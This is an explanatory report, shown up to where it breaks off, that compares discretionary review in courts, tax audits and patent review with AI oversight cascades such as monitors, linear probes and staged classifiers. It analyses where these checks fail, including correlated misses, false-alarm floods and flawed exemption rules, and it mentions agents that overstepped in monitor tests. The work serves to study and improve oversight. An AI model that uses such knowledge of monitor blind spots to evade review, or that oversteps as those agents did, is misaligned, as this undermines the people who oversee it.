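# Discretionary escalation in layered review systems, and what it teaches AI oversight

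## How layered review works and how its errors are counted

In layered review, a cheap or plentiful reviewer checks most cases and a better, scarcer one checks few. Each level of review is a tier. Sending a case to a higher tier is escalation, and the selection rule is whatever determines which cases go up, such as a judge's vote, a computer score or a lottery. Courts, tax agencies, benefit boards and companies that run AI systems all use layered review because they make more decisions than their best reviewers can check.

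The Supreme Court of the United States sits at the top of one such system. Litigants filed 3,856 cases there in the term that began in October 2024, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The justices heard argument in 73 cases that term and issued 56 signed opinions. In most of the rest, the lower court's ruling stood. Lawyers call this discretionary review, meaning that the higher tier may agree or refuse to hear a case, usually without giving reasons. Certiorari is the order by which the Court agrees to hear a case it was free to decline.

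The IRS, which collects federal taxes in the United States, processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025. It closed 497,621 audits that year, roughly one for every 545 forms. In an audit, a higher tier fully examines one case. Most returns go through as filed. The IRS picks the others by methods that include random sampling and computerized screening, according to its *Compliance presence* page. A cheaper tier below the auditors is a program that compares each return with what employers and other third parties reported about the same person. The IRS closed another 987,460 cases through this program.

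The third and newest example is Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. It is an agent, meaning that it runs commands and changes files by itself. It can ask its user to approve each step, but users accepted 93% of those requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces these approvals. A monitor is an automated check that reads what an AI system does and scores or flags it. Safe actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. A fast model answers yes or no on riskier ones, and if it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about whether to block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the matter goes to a human. This is a cascade, a chain of checks in which each passes only some cases on to one that takes more work.

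Much may come to depend on such arrangements. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that the foundations of current AI oversight methods are likely to erode without intervention.

### What review is for

Whether a selection rule is good depends on what the review is meant to achieve. In *Agency Appellate Systems*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to identify and publish the purposes of their appeal systems, since the purpose should determine which cases the system hears. Its long list of possible purposes includes correcting errors, making decisions consistent, making policy, and keeping the organization aware of its own problems. This report needs only four purposes, including deterrence, which is not on the ACUS list.

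The obvious purpose of review is to correct wrong decisions. For that purpose, the best cases to review are those most likely to be wrong, weighted by how much harm the mistake would do.

The possibility of review deters people whose cases nobody opens. A taxpayer who thinks an audit is possible may report honestly, and this effect depends more on the chance of an audit than on what any single audit finds. Even returns that look innocent therefore need some chance of review, because otherwise people could cheat safely by making their returns look that way.

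Measuring quality means finding out how often the lower tier errs overall, which requires a representative sample of its decisions. The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the higher tier overturns, is a poor guide to the overall error rate if reviewers picked those decisions because they looked doubtful.

Review can also settle rules for later cases. When a clerical slip causes a benefit claim to be wrongly refused, the error is well worth correcting, but the correction doesn't help decide other claims. A claim that depends on an ambiguous phrase in the statute may be worth hearing even if the lower tier got it right, because thousands of later claims will depend on the same phrase.

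There are five competing views on how to choose cases for review by the top tier. One is to pick the most important cases, meaning those whose answers will govern many others. Another is to escalate the most suspicious cases, because an audit is most likely to find a problem there. Supporters of random selection want every case to have a known chance of review, so that the results represent all cases and no one can count on avoiding it. Others would rely on complaints from the people affected or from lower-level staff, arguing that they know where the harm is. The fifth view is that every case should be reviewed, because any rule for leaving cases out will miss some that should have been checked.

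This disagreement is partly about purpose. People who want the top tier to choose cases by importance mostly care about settled rules, while people who want random choice care about measurement and deterrence, so a court and a tax agency could each be right to choose differently. But review prompted by suspicion, review prompted by complaints and full review all aim chiefly to correct errors. The dispute there is over which finds more errors for the same money, and arithmetic can partly settle it.

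### A million actions a day

Suppose an AI company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is one in 10,000. A monitor reads every action and flags those that may need escalation. Its recall, the share of bad cases that it catches, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, is 1%. The monitor therefore flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

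People then have to read what the monitor flagged, and they can manage 500 cases a day. This is the review budget: the number of audits, or their cost, that the higher tiers can afford in a period. If they draw their 500 at random from the 10,089 flagged actions, they will meet 4 or 5 harmful ones. About 95 go by unread, ten because the monitor missed them and the rest because nobody got that far down the pile. (A monitor that gave scores instead of bare flags would let people start with the worst, and that is the main attraction of escalating by suspicion.)

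The trouble lies in the precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact bad. Here it is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, and the general formula is

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the effect for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000 would have a precision of about 2%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for two alarms in three to be real. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false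 alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

So the number of harmful actions that reach reviewers within a fixed review budget depends more on the monitor's false-positive rate than on its recall. In the example, raising recall to 100% while keeping the false-positive rate at 1% would increase the average number of harmful actions among the 500 from 4.5 to 5. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 41.

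### Adding a second check

Few monitors can cut their false-positive rate tenfold without losing recall. It is easier to get the same result by putting a second check between the monitor and the human reviewers. This check takes more resources per case but only has to examine the 10,089 flagged actions. Medicine has long done this. In HIV testing, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains, a highly sensitive test comes first and a highly specific one confirms the positives. The second test can be expensive or laborious because only the positives need it.

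Say the second check keeps 90% of the harmful actions that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Cases remaining | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | 200 | 281 | 29% |

People can now read every remaining case, with 219 audits to spare. If they recognise 95% of the harmful actions they read, they catch about 77 of the original 100. Without the second check, they would have caught about 4.

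The 77 comes from multiplying the tiers' recalls, 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.77. Recalls multiply because each tier loses some bad cases that no later tier sees. Five tiers at 90% each would catch only 59 of the 100. The first check also sets a ceiling, since even excellent reviewers cannot find an action that never reached them. A chain is still worth having when the budget is tight, because it gives people a pile they can finish, which can more than make up for the cases it misses.

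Real figures are close to these invented ones. Anthropic tested its two-stage monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone had a recall of 93.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%. The second stage lowered recall to 83% and the false-positive rate to 0.4%, so it kept about 89% of the dangerous actions it received and about 5% of the false alarms. The recall figures are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous cases.

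### When tiers make the same mistakes

That 89% is the recall on actions that had already passed the first stage, and recalls measured this way can always be multiplied. But organizations often test each stage separately on the same set of known bad cases and multiply the results. This is valid only if the stages err independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same case.

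In the example, each automated check misses 10 harmful actions in 100, and if their misses are independent, the second check loses 9 of the 90 it receives. If both checks miss the same ten instead, the second passes on all 90, and people catch 85 or 86 of them. So in a chain where every tier must flag a case, shared misses push recall above the product of the tiers' individual recalls. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel infection in French sheep, gives the general rule that the recall of two tests in series is the product of their recalls, r₁r₂, plus the covariance between them, which measures how far they succeed and fail on the same cases. Here the covariance is 0.09, which raises the combined recall of the two checks from 0.81 to 0.90.

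This doesn't help a company that added the second check to find what the first one missed. That company would run both checks on all 1,000,000 actions and escalate whatever either one flags. If each check catches 90% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they would miss one harmful action in 100. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* does the same calculation for a repeated bowel-cancer test, gets 99%, and warns that positively correlated results are more plausible. If both checks miss the same ten actions, recall stays at 90% and the second check adds only false alarms.

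Shared false alarms do the real damage to a chain. Suppose the second check still flags 2% of all harmless actions, but many of them are ones the first check also flagged, so it flags 20% of the harmless actions it receives. Then 2,000 harmless actions reach human reviewers along with the 81 harmful ones. The reviewers can read only 500 of the 2,081, so they catch 18 or 19 harmful actions instead of 77. A correlation of only about 0.13 between the two checks' false alarms is enough to cause this, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means perfect agreement.

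Correlations among AI models are commonly higher than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. With k judges and an average error correlation c, a panel is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. Kohli measured c at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them would never bring the total above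 2.6.

The newest models' errors are no less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the same questions, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, which is mildly encouraging for cascades that put a cheap model below an expensive one. However, all three studies scored models on questions and answers, so their correlations may not carry over to false alarms about an agent's actions.

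People and machines can also miss the same cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one plainly dangerous command among the routine approval requests in a coding session. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the company's monitor blocked 937. Based on the published counts, 110 got past both, compared with about 100 expected if the testers' and monitor's decisions were independent. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medical tests. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among the first one's positives and less sensitive among its negatives.

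The example's most generous assumption is that people recognise 95% of the harmful actions they read. The testers in this study recognised 13.6%. At that rate, the people at the end of the chain would catch 11 of the 81 harmful actions that reach them, so the whole system would catch 11 of 100. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers were approving prompts in the middle of another task, without knowing what the study measured. A reviewer whose whole job is to read 281 cases, more than a quarter of them harmful, has much more reason to look closely and would presumably do better, though 95% is still an assumption.

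## The case for letting the top reviewer choose by importance

The US Supreme Court is the best-known top tier that chooses its cases by importance. The losing side in a lower court files a petition for certiorari, in which it has to persuade the justices that the case is worth their time. Showing that the lower court got it wrong is not enough. The winning side can file a brief in opposition, and outsiders can file briefs of their own.

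Law clerks, mostly young lawyers who work for one justice for a year, read the petitions first. Most justices pool their clerks, so one clerk reads each petition and writes a memo with a summary and a recommendation for all the participating justices. The Chief Justice then circulates a "discuss list" of petitions worth discussing, and any other justice can add to it. Most petitions never make the list, and the Court denies them without discussion.

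The justices vote on the listed petitions at about two dozen private conferences a term, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions*, and usually announce the results the following Monday. Under the "rule of four", four of the nine justices can vote to take a case, so a minority can put a question before the whole Court. A denial is normally a single line with no reasons. It sets no precedent and doesn't mean the justices agree with the lower court.

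The Court often carries a petition over to a later conference before granting it, a practice lawyers call relisting, but a relisted petition can still fail. Supreme Court Report's *The Counsel Table*, which covers paid petitions from the 2017 to 2025 terms, lists one government lawyer with 56 cases, of which the Court relisted 42 and granted 2.

In the term that began in October 2024, the Court considered 4,021 petitions and granted 68, according to *The Statistics* (2025), the Harvard Law Review's annual tally.

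| October Term 2024 | Petitions considered | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Unpaid | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |
| All | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |

The unpaid petitions come from people who cannot afford the filing fee, many of them prisoners. The Court was about 30 times as likely to grant a paid petition as an unpaid one. Many unpaid petitioners have no lawyer, so part of the gap may come from how they present their cases rather than from the questions the cases raise. The 2025 term, which ended in October 2026, was about the same size. Supreme Court Report's *Questions presented* counts 1,432 paid and 2,702 unpaid petitions, and its *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases decided by written opinion.

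The justices gained this much choice in stages. Before 1891 the Court had to decide every case that litigants properly brought to it, and its backlog ran to several years. Congress then created the circuit courts of appeals to take most appeals, and made some of their rulings, including those on taxes and bankruptcy, reviewable only by certiorari. The Judiciary Act of 1925 made certiorari the normal way to reach the Court. In 1988 Congress ended nearly all the remaining mandatory appeals, including many in which a lower court had struck down a statute.

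### One answer for many cases

Supporters of this system argue that the top reviewer can hear too few cases to correct most errors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the regional federal courts of appeals, one level down, received 41,824 cases in fiscal year 2025. The justices reviewed 52 of those courts' rulings in full opinions in the 2024 term. If the appeals courts got 2% of their cases wrong, they would make more than 800 errors a year, and a Supreme Court that did nothing but correct them at its current pace would leave over 90% in place. Supporters think the Court can do far more good by answering recurring questions, because every lower court must then apply the answer.

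*Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha*, which the Court agreed to hear in October 2026, is a case of this kind. It is one of many pending lawsuits over the Trump administration's claim that it can deny bond hearings to arrested noncitizens who were never lawfully admitted, even if they have lived in the United States for decades. Vladeck (2026) points out in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* that the justices did not follow the government's advice about which of these cases to use. They also agreed to decide only what the immigration statute means, not whether denying the hearings violates the Constitution. So the justices choose which question to answer, which case to answer it in, and how much to decide at once.

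The Supreme Court's Rule 10 describes what the Court looks for when choosing cases. It is more likely to take a case when federal appeals courts or state high courts have given conflicting answers on the same point of federal law, or when a lower court has decided an important federal question that the Supreme Court has not settled but should. It rarely takes a case merely because a lower court misread the facts or misapplied a correctly stated rule.

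Conflicts between courts matter because federal law is supposed to be the same everywhere. Narechania (2022), in *Certiorari in Important Cases*, cites *Nichols v. United States*, in which the outcome for a defendant in the Kansas City area depended on whether he lived on the Missouri side or the Kansas side. Some justices say the Court has a duty to resolve such conflicts because it tacitly promised Congress uniformity in return for control over its docket. Conflict is also a fairly easy sign of importance to check, because a clerk can usually find out whether two courts disagree without working out which of them is right.

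Supporters also think the Court should often wait while lower courts consider a question, a practice lawyers call percolation. Once several courts have tried to answer it, the justices can compare the reasoning and see how each answer works in practice. If the lower courts all end up agreeing, the Court may not need to step in. But waiting harms people who live under the wrong answer in the meantime.

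### What the justices pick

Perry's *Deciding to Decide* (1991) draws on interviews with justices and dozens of their former clerks. Perry called a conflict between courts "the single most important generalizable factor" in whether a petition seemed worth granting. But a justice who thought a ruling was wrong might still vote against hearing the case, for fear that the Court would uphold the ruling and extend it to the whole country. Perry's interviewees called this a defensive denial. Because of such votes, a lack of review doesn't show that a question is minor.

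A conflict shows that a question is open, but not how important it is. In *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Caldeira and Wright (1988) studied one way the justices might judge importance. Writing a brief costs money, so an outside group that files one signals that it expects the case to matter. Among petitions from the 1982 term, the Court was more likely to take a case if outside groups had filed briefs at the petition stage, even when those briefs urged it not to.

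Outside groups now send this signal often. They filed 7,218 briefs at the petition stage in cases from the 2017 to 2025 terms, according to Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, led 239 of them and the US Chamber of Commerce led 142. The justices learn less from each brief when one group files so many. Sending the signal also takes an organization, so a question that affects thousands of unrepresented prisoners may attract no briefs.

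The federal government's petitions have the highest success rate. While Elizabeth Prelogar was the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, the Court granted 47 of the 90 cases listed under Prelogar's name in Supreme Court Report's tables. For Noel Francisco, who held the post earlier, it granted 26 of 67. This is partly because the government loses many more cases than it asks the Court to review, and its lawyers hold back the weaker ones. Their screening adds a tier of review that most litigants don't have.

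Importance is still a matter of judgment. In *The Philosophy of Certiorari*, Cordray and Cordray (2004) examined voting records in the docket books of Justices Brennan and Marshall. The justices considered the same petitions under the same Rule 10, yet disagreed considerably about which cases deserved full review. Even justices who usually agreed on how to decide cases often voted very differently on which cases to hear. Cordray and Cordray trace much of the difference to beliefs about the Court's role, such as how much uniformity matters and whether the Court should promote social change. If they are right, reading the petitions more carefully would not bring the justices into agreement, because they disagree about what the top tier is for.

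The Court's opinions often include a sentence on why it took the case. Narechania looked for patterns in the wording of thousands of these sentences, concentrating on cases without a conflict between lower courts. Wars, depressions, major new laws and new appointments to the Court all shifted its choice of cases, and the docket seems to have become more volatile in recent years. Words about overruling precedent were more characteristic of the Court under John Roberts, Chief Justice since 2005, than under any other Chief Justice since the 1920s.

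These sentences can explain choices that otherwise look odd. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), a videographer wanted to sue North Carolina for copying footage of the salvage of the pirate Blackbeard's ship. The lower courts agreed with one another, and the Court's own precedents all but dictated the result. The Court affirmed, explaining that it had taken the case because the appeals court had held a federal statute invalid. Yet the Court has turned away other cases in which a lower court struck down a federal statute, without explaining the difference. Narechania's evidence also covers only cases that the Court accepted, so we can't tell from it whether the same considerations were present in the thousands of petitions that the justices denied.

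The results suggest that the justices also choose cases partly because they suspect the ruling below is wrong. Of the 59 certiorari cases that the Court decided with full opinions in the 2024 term, it affirmed 15 and reversed or vacated (cancelled) the lower ruling in 44, according to *The Statistics*. That 75% reversal rate would be surprising if the justices ignored whether the ruling below looked wrong. The 15 affirmances still count as successes for people who value settled rules, though a reviewer looking only for errors would have wasted effort on them.

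### Silence, clerks and uncorrected errors

Some scholars Narechania quotes call the standard "hopelessly indeterminate", and others say it leaves the justices free to pursue their own policy goals. The usual defence is that explaining nearly 4,000 denials a year would use up the time that discretion is meant to save. The explanations might also mislead, since the justices can vote against the same petition for different reasons. One may think the question unimportant while another thinks the facts too messy to give a clear answer.

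That defence works well for silent denials but is weak for silent grants. Narechania wants the Court to build up a body of reasoned decisions about when it grants review, which would take little writing at 68 grants a year. Even a denial can convey some information with little extra work. Since 1927 the Texas Supreme Court has been able to refuse a case in a way that marks the lower court's opinion as a correct statement of the law. This has made more than 4,100 lower-court decisions binding across Texas without a full hearing in the top court.

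Failing to give reasons does more damage when the top tier intervenes. The Court also rules on emergency applications, which often ask it to suspend a lower court's order while a case continues. By Vladeck's count, the full Court made 133 such rulings in the 2025 term and granted 21 requests. Some five years earlier, it averaged about 70 rulings and 8 to 10 grants. The Court gave no explanation for one of the 21, which concerned deporting people to countries other than their own. Vladeck objects that the justices had seemed newly committed to explaining these interventions. The case for choosing by importance strengthens his objection, because if the point of review is to give lower courts a rule, an intervention without reasons gives them very little to apply.

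Relying on clerks creates a different problem. If one inexperienced lawyer overlooks what matters in a petition, every justice in the pool gets the same flawed memo, and their decisions share an error that separate readings might have caught. Clerks may also have an incentive to recommend denial, because a mistaken denial usually goes unnoticed, while a mistaken grant can become public. In the 2024 term the Court dismissed three cases after deciding that it should not have taken them, which is embarrassing for whoever recommended them.

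Defenders reply that clerks only advise. Any justice can read the petition, add it to the discuss list, or stay out of the pool and have petitions read separately. Losing parties with an important question often have experienced lawyers who know how to make it stand out, and if the Court misses the question once, another case will probably raise it. This last point is the most reassuring for the Court's purpose of settling rules, but it doesn't help the person whose case the clerk misjudged.

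The most serious complaint against choosing by importance comes from people like a prisoner whose appeal failed because a court misapplied a settled rule. The prisoner has suffered a real wrong, but the case may be a poor candidate for certiorari precisely because the rule is settled. The reply is that correcting such errors is the job of the courts of appeals. So the argument for letting the top court choose its cases depends on having a lower tier that must hear the cases brought to it. New Hampshire and West Virginia have acted as though they accept this. Both once let their supreme courts choose their cases even though neither had an intermediate appeals court, so losing parties had no right of appeal in most cases. New Hampshire made review mandatory for the vast majority of cases from 2004, and West Virginia did so for all cases from 2010.

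The Court also corrects some errors in bulk. In the 2024 term it vacated 73 lower-court rulings by brief order, without a full opinion. These orders typically send a case back for the lower court to reconsider in light of a new Supreme Court decision. The justices may hold similar petitions while they decide the leading case, then return them all together. People whose own cases got almost no hearing can then benefit from the full hearing of the leading case, but this corrects only errors that the new decision bears on.

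### Two other bodies with a choice

Meta set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to allow on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to the board after Meta turns them down, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board looks for cases that affect many users, matter to public debate or raise questions about Meta's policies. In 2022 it received roughly 1.3 million appeals from users and published about a dozen full decisions, a far smaller share than the Supreme Court takes. It now also publishes short decisions in cases where Meta reversed itself after the board drew attention to a post.

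The board's decision on a post binds Meta, but its policy recommendations do not, which makes this a weaker arrangement than the Supreme Court's. A dozen corrected posts are a negligible share of a million appeals, so almost all the value of choosing by importance depends on whether Meta accepts the recommendations and changes how its moderators and software treat similar posts.

The US Patent and Trademark Office shows how quickly a discretionary system can change. Companies accused of infringing a patent often ask the office to review whether it should have granted the patent. The challenger must show a reasonable likelihood of success, but the director can refuse even a strong petition, and the law leaves almost no room to appeal. Before 2025, panels of the office's judges decided on the director's behalf and accepted about two petitions in three. In March 2025 the acting director began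 to consider discretionary grounds for refusal separately, before any panel looked at the strength of the challenge. In October a new director, John Squires, took over the whole decision and began announcing most results in brief notices. By late 2025 the office was accepting fewer than half of the petitions, although Congress had not changed the statute.

Some of the grounds for refusal have little to do with importance in the Supreme Court's sense. The patent office may decline a review because a court will soon hold a trial about the same patent, or because the patent has been in force for years and its owner has come to rely on it. Either ground could block review of a patent that dozens of companies are accused of infringing, even though a ruling on it would settle dozens of disputes. Supporters can answer that the policy avoids duplicate proceedings and protects investment. Still, it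 shows that discretion allows a reviewer to choose cases by criteria other than importance, and the patent office has no equivalent of the Supreme Court's rule of four, which lets a minority of justices insist on a hearing.

### Rulings that a monitor can reuse

An AI company could use the same idea by escalating actions whose review would produce a rule for its monitors. In the earlier example, the first check flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones a day, and people can read 500. Suppose 3,000 of the false alarms come from agents using passwords that their users stored for that purpose. A person could examine one such action and decide when this is allowed, and the company could add that rule to the monitor's instructions.

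If the monitor applies the rule correctly, it will flag 7,089 actions a day instead of 10,089. People reading 500 of them at random would then find an average of 6.3 harmful ones instead of 4.5. The single audit that produced the rule would therefore help them find almost two more harmful actions a day for as long as the rule stays sound. The audited action was innocent, and it might never have been picked if actions were selected only by how suspicious they looked.

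To find such cases, the company could group its flags by situation, count how often each situation arises, and look for groups in which two monitors, or two human reviewers, give conflicting answers. Conflicting answers would be an easy sign that a question is open, as they are for the Supreme Court's clerks. This method would miss questions on which every monitor makes the same mistake, as the models in Kohli's study sometimes did. The reviewer would also have to write down reasons, because a monitor can't infer the limits of a permission from "allowed" alone. Once the rule is ready, the company could rerun the monitor on similar flags still waiting for review, much as the Supreme Court sends back the petitions it has held.

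A wrong rule affects just as many cases. Suppose the password exemption also covers 10 of the 90 harmful actions that the monitor used to flag each day. People reading 500 flags would still find 5.7 harmful actions a day, more than before the ruling, so their results would look better even though ten harmful actions a day went through unreviewed. If the company already has the second automated check described earlier, people have time to read every remaining case. Removing false alarms then gains nothing, and the faulty exemption cuts the harmful actions they catch from about 77 to 68. Choosing by importance therefore helps most when reviewers have more flags than they can read, and even then someone needs to keep checking a sample of what each new rule lets through.

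## The case for escalating what looks most suspicious

Most cases in a large system are fine, so an audit of a typical case finds nothing. People who favour escalation by suspicion therefore want to audit the cases most likely to have something wrong. They would audit a tax return with a false deduction even if the law on deductions had been settled for fifty years, while a court that chooses cases by importance would decline to hear it.

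To act on this view, an organization needs a score for how suspicious each case looks and a rule for using the scores to decide which cases to audit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied the rule in 1933, but a good score is harder to get.

### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Suppose a monitor gives each case a score, s. The likelihood ratio compares how often bad and good cases get that score:

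likelihood ratio = P(s | bad) / P(s | good)

The numerator is the probability that a bad case gets the score s, and the denominator is the same probability for a good case. A ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as common among bad cases as among good ones. At a ratio of 1 the score is not evidence either way, and below 1 it is evidence that the case is good.

Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest recall for a given limit on the false-positive rate flags cases in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the limit. Suppose a rule instead flags a group of cases with a ratio of 5 and skips a group with a ratio of 20, and both groups contain the same number of good cases. Flagging the second group in place of the first would leave the false-positive rate unchanged and catch four times as many bad cases as the first group contains. The same kind of swap improves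 any rule that departs from the ranking.

A review budget limits the number of audits rather than the false-positive rate, but ranking cases by likelihood ratio is still best. The odds that a case is bad equal its likelihood ratio times the overall odds, which are the same for every case, so a higher ratio always means a better chance that an audit will find a problem. If some bad cases do more harm than others, or some audits use more of the budget, the reviewer should rank cases by the chance that each is bad times the harm it would do, divided by the share of the budget its audit would use.

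The monitor doesn't have to report likelihood ratios. Any score works if cases with higher scores are more likely to be bad. Probabilities that are right on average aren't enough, as Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) explain in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* for systems that choose between cheap and expensive models. The same applies to audits. If 1% of cases are bad and a monitor gives every case a 1% chance of being bad, its probabilities are right on average, but every likelihood ratio is 1, so auditing the cases with the highest scores is the same as auditing at random.

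### Spending a budget of 400

Say a monitor has sorted 10,000 cases, 100 of them bad, into three bands. An audit costs 1 and the budget is 400.

| Score band | Cases | Bad | Share bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 60 | 20% | 24.8 |
| Middle | 1,700 | 30 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Low | 8,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.12 |

Reviewers who audited 400 cases at random would catch 4 bad ones on average. If they started with the most suspicious cases instead, they would audit the whole high band and catch 60, then use their last 100 audits on the middle band and catch about 2 more, for a total of about 62.

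But those last 100 audits are poor value. Suppose the organization can buy a second automated check that costs 0.1 per case, catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Running it on the 2,000 cases in the high and middle bands costs 200, which leaves 200 for audits. The check splits each band into flagged and unflagged cases, which changes the order in which cases should be audited.

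| Group | Cases | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, flagged | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Middle, flagged | 108 | 24 | 22% |
| High, not flagged | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| Middle, not flagged | 1,592 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Low, not checked | 8,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

Reviewers audit all 168 flagged cases and catch 72 bad ones. They use the remaining 32 audits on high-band cases that the check did not flag, which catches between 1 and 2 more. The total is about 74, so using half the budget for something other than audits catches 12 more bad cases.

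Likelihood ratios explain the new order. A flag from the second check has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the check errs independently of the original score, this ratio multiplies the one from the score, so a flagged middle-band case has a ratio of about 28 and ranks above an unchecked high-band case. If the check tends to miss the same cases as the score, the gain is smaller.

The gain also depends on the price of the second check. At 0.15 per case, running it on all 2,000 cases would leave only 100 audits, and reviewers would catch about 57 bad cases, fewer than with no second check. Running it only on the high band would also be wasteful, because the budget already covers auditing every case there. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) describes a method that more than doubled the recall of a naive baseline in a code-review test. The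 method ranks cases by likelihood ratio and trades off spending on monitors against spending on interventions.

Under either plan, reviewers never audit the low band. An audit there has a one in 800 chance of finding a bad case, so a reviewer who only wants to catch bad cases today is right to skip it. But the band's ten bad cases get through every time, and reviewers would have no way to notice if ten became forty.

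### Probes, and the cascade in Gemini

An AI company needs a first check cheap enough to run on everything. A second language model can do the checking, but if it is about as capable as the model it watches, it may double the cost of each answer. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run a much cheaper kind of monitor first.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful. Developers set the weights by training the probe on texts they already know to be harmful or harmless.

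Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example for a mid-sized open Google model. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

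*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. It lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, immediately treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends those in between to a language model, which decides.

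The Gemini cascade escalates the cases where the probe is least certain, rather than those that look worst. This makes sense when the first tier can act by itself, because a second opinion on a prompt with an extreme score would rarely change the outcome. Money for review is better spent on uncertain cases. Where only an audit can establish that something is wrong, as with most tax returns, the worst-looking cases should still be escalated first.

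On its own, the probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, though the two had different strengths.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on harmful requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
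| Misses on conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Kramár and colleagues combined their results into one weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting makes sense when harmful prompts are rare, because most flags are then false alarms, as in the earlier example of a million actions a day, though it may look lenient towards attackers.

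The weighted error was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best results came from sending Flash about 8% of prompts. Sending more made the results worse, presumably because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. A stronger second tier didn't help either. Pairing the probe with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of spending. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain, but the fifty-fold difference in cost is large enough that this doesn't matter. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in the public version of Gemini.

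### What Anthropic and OpenAI run

Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added about 23% to computing costs.

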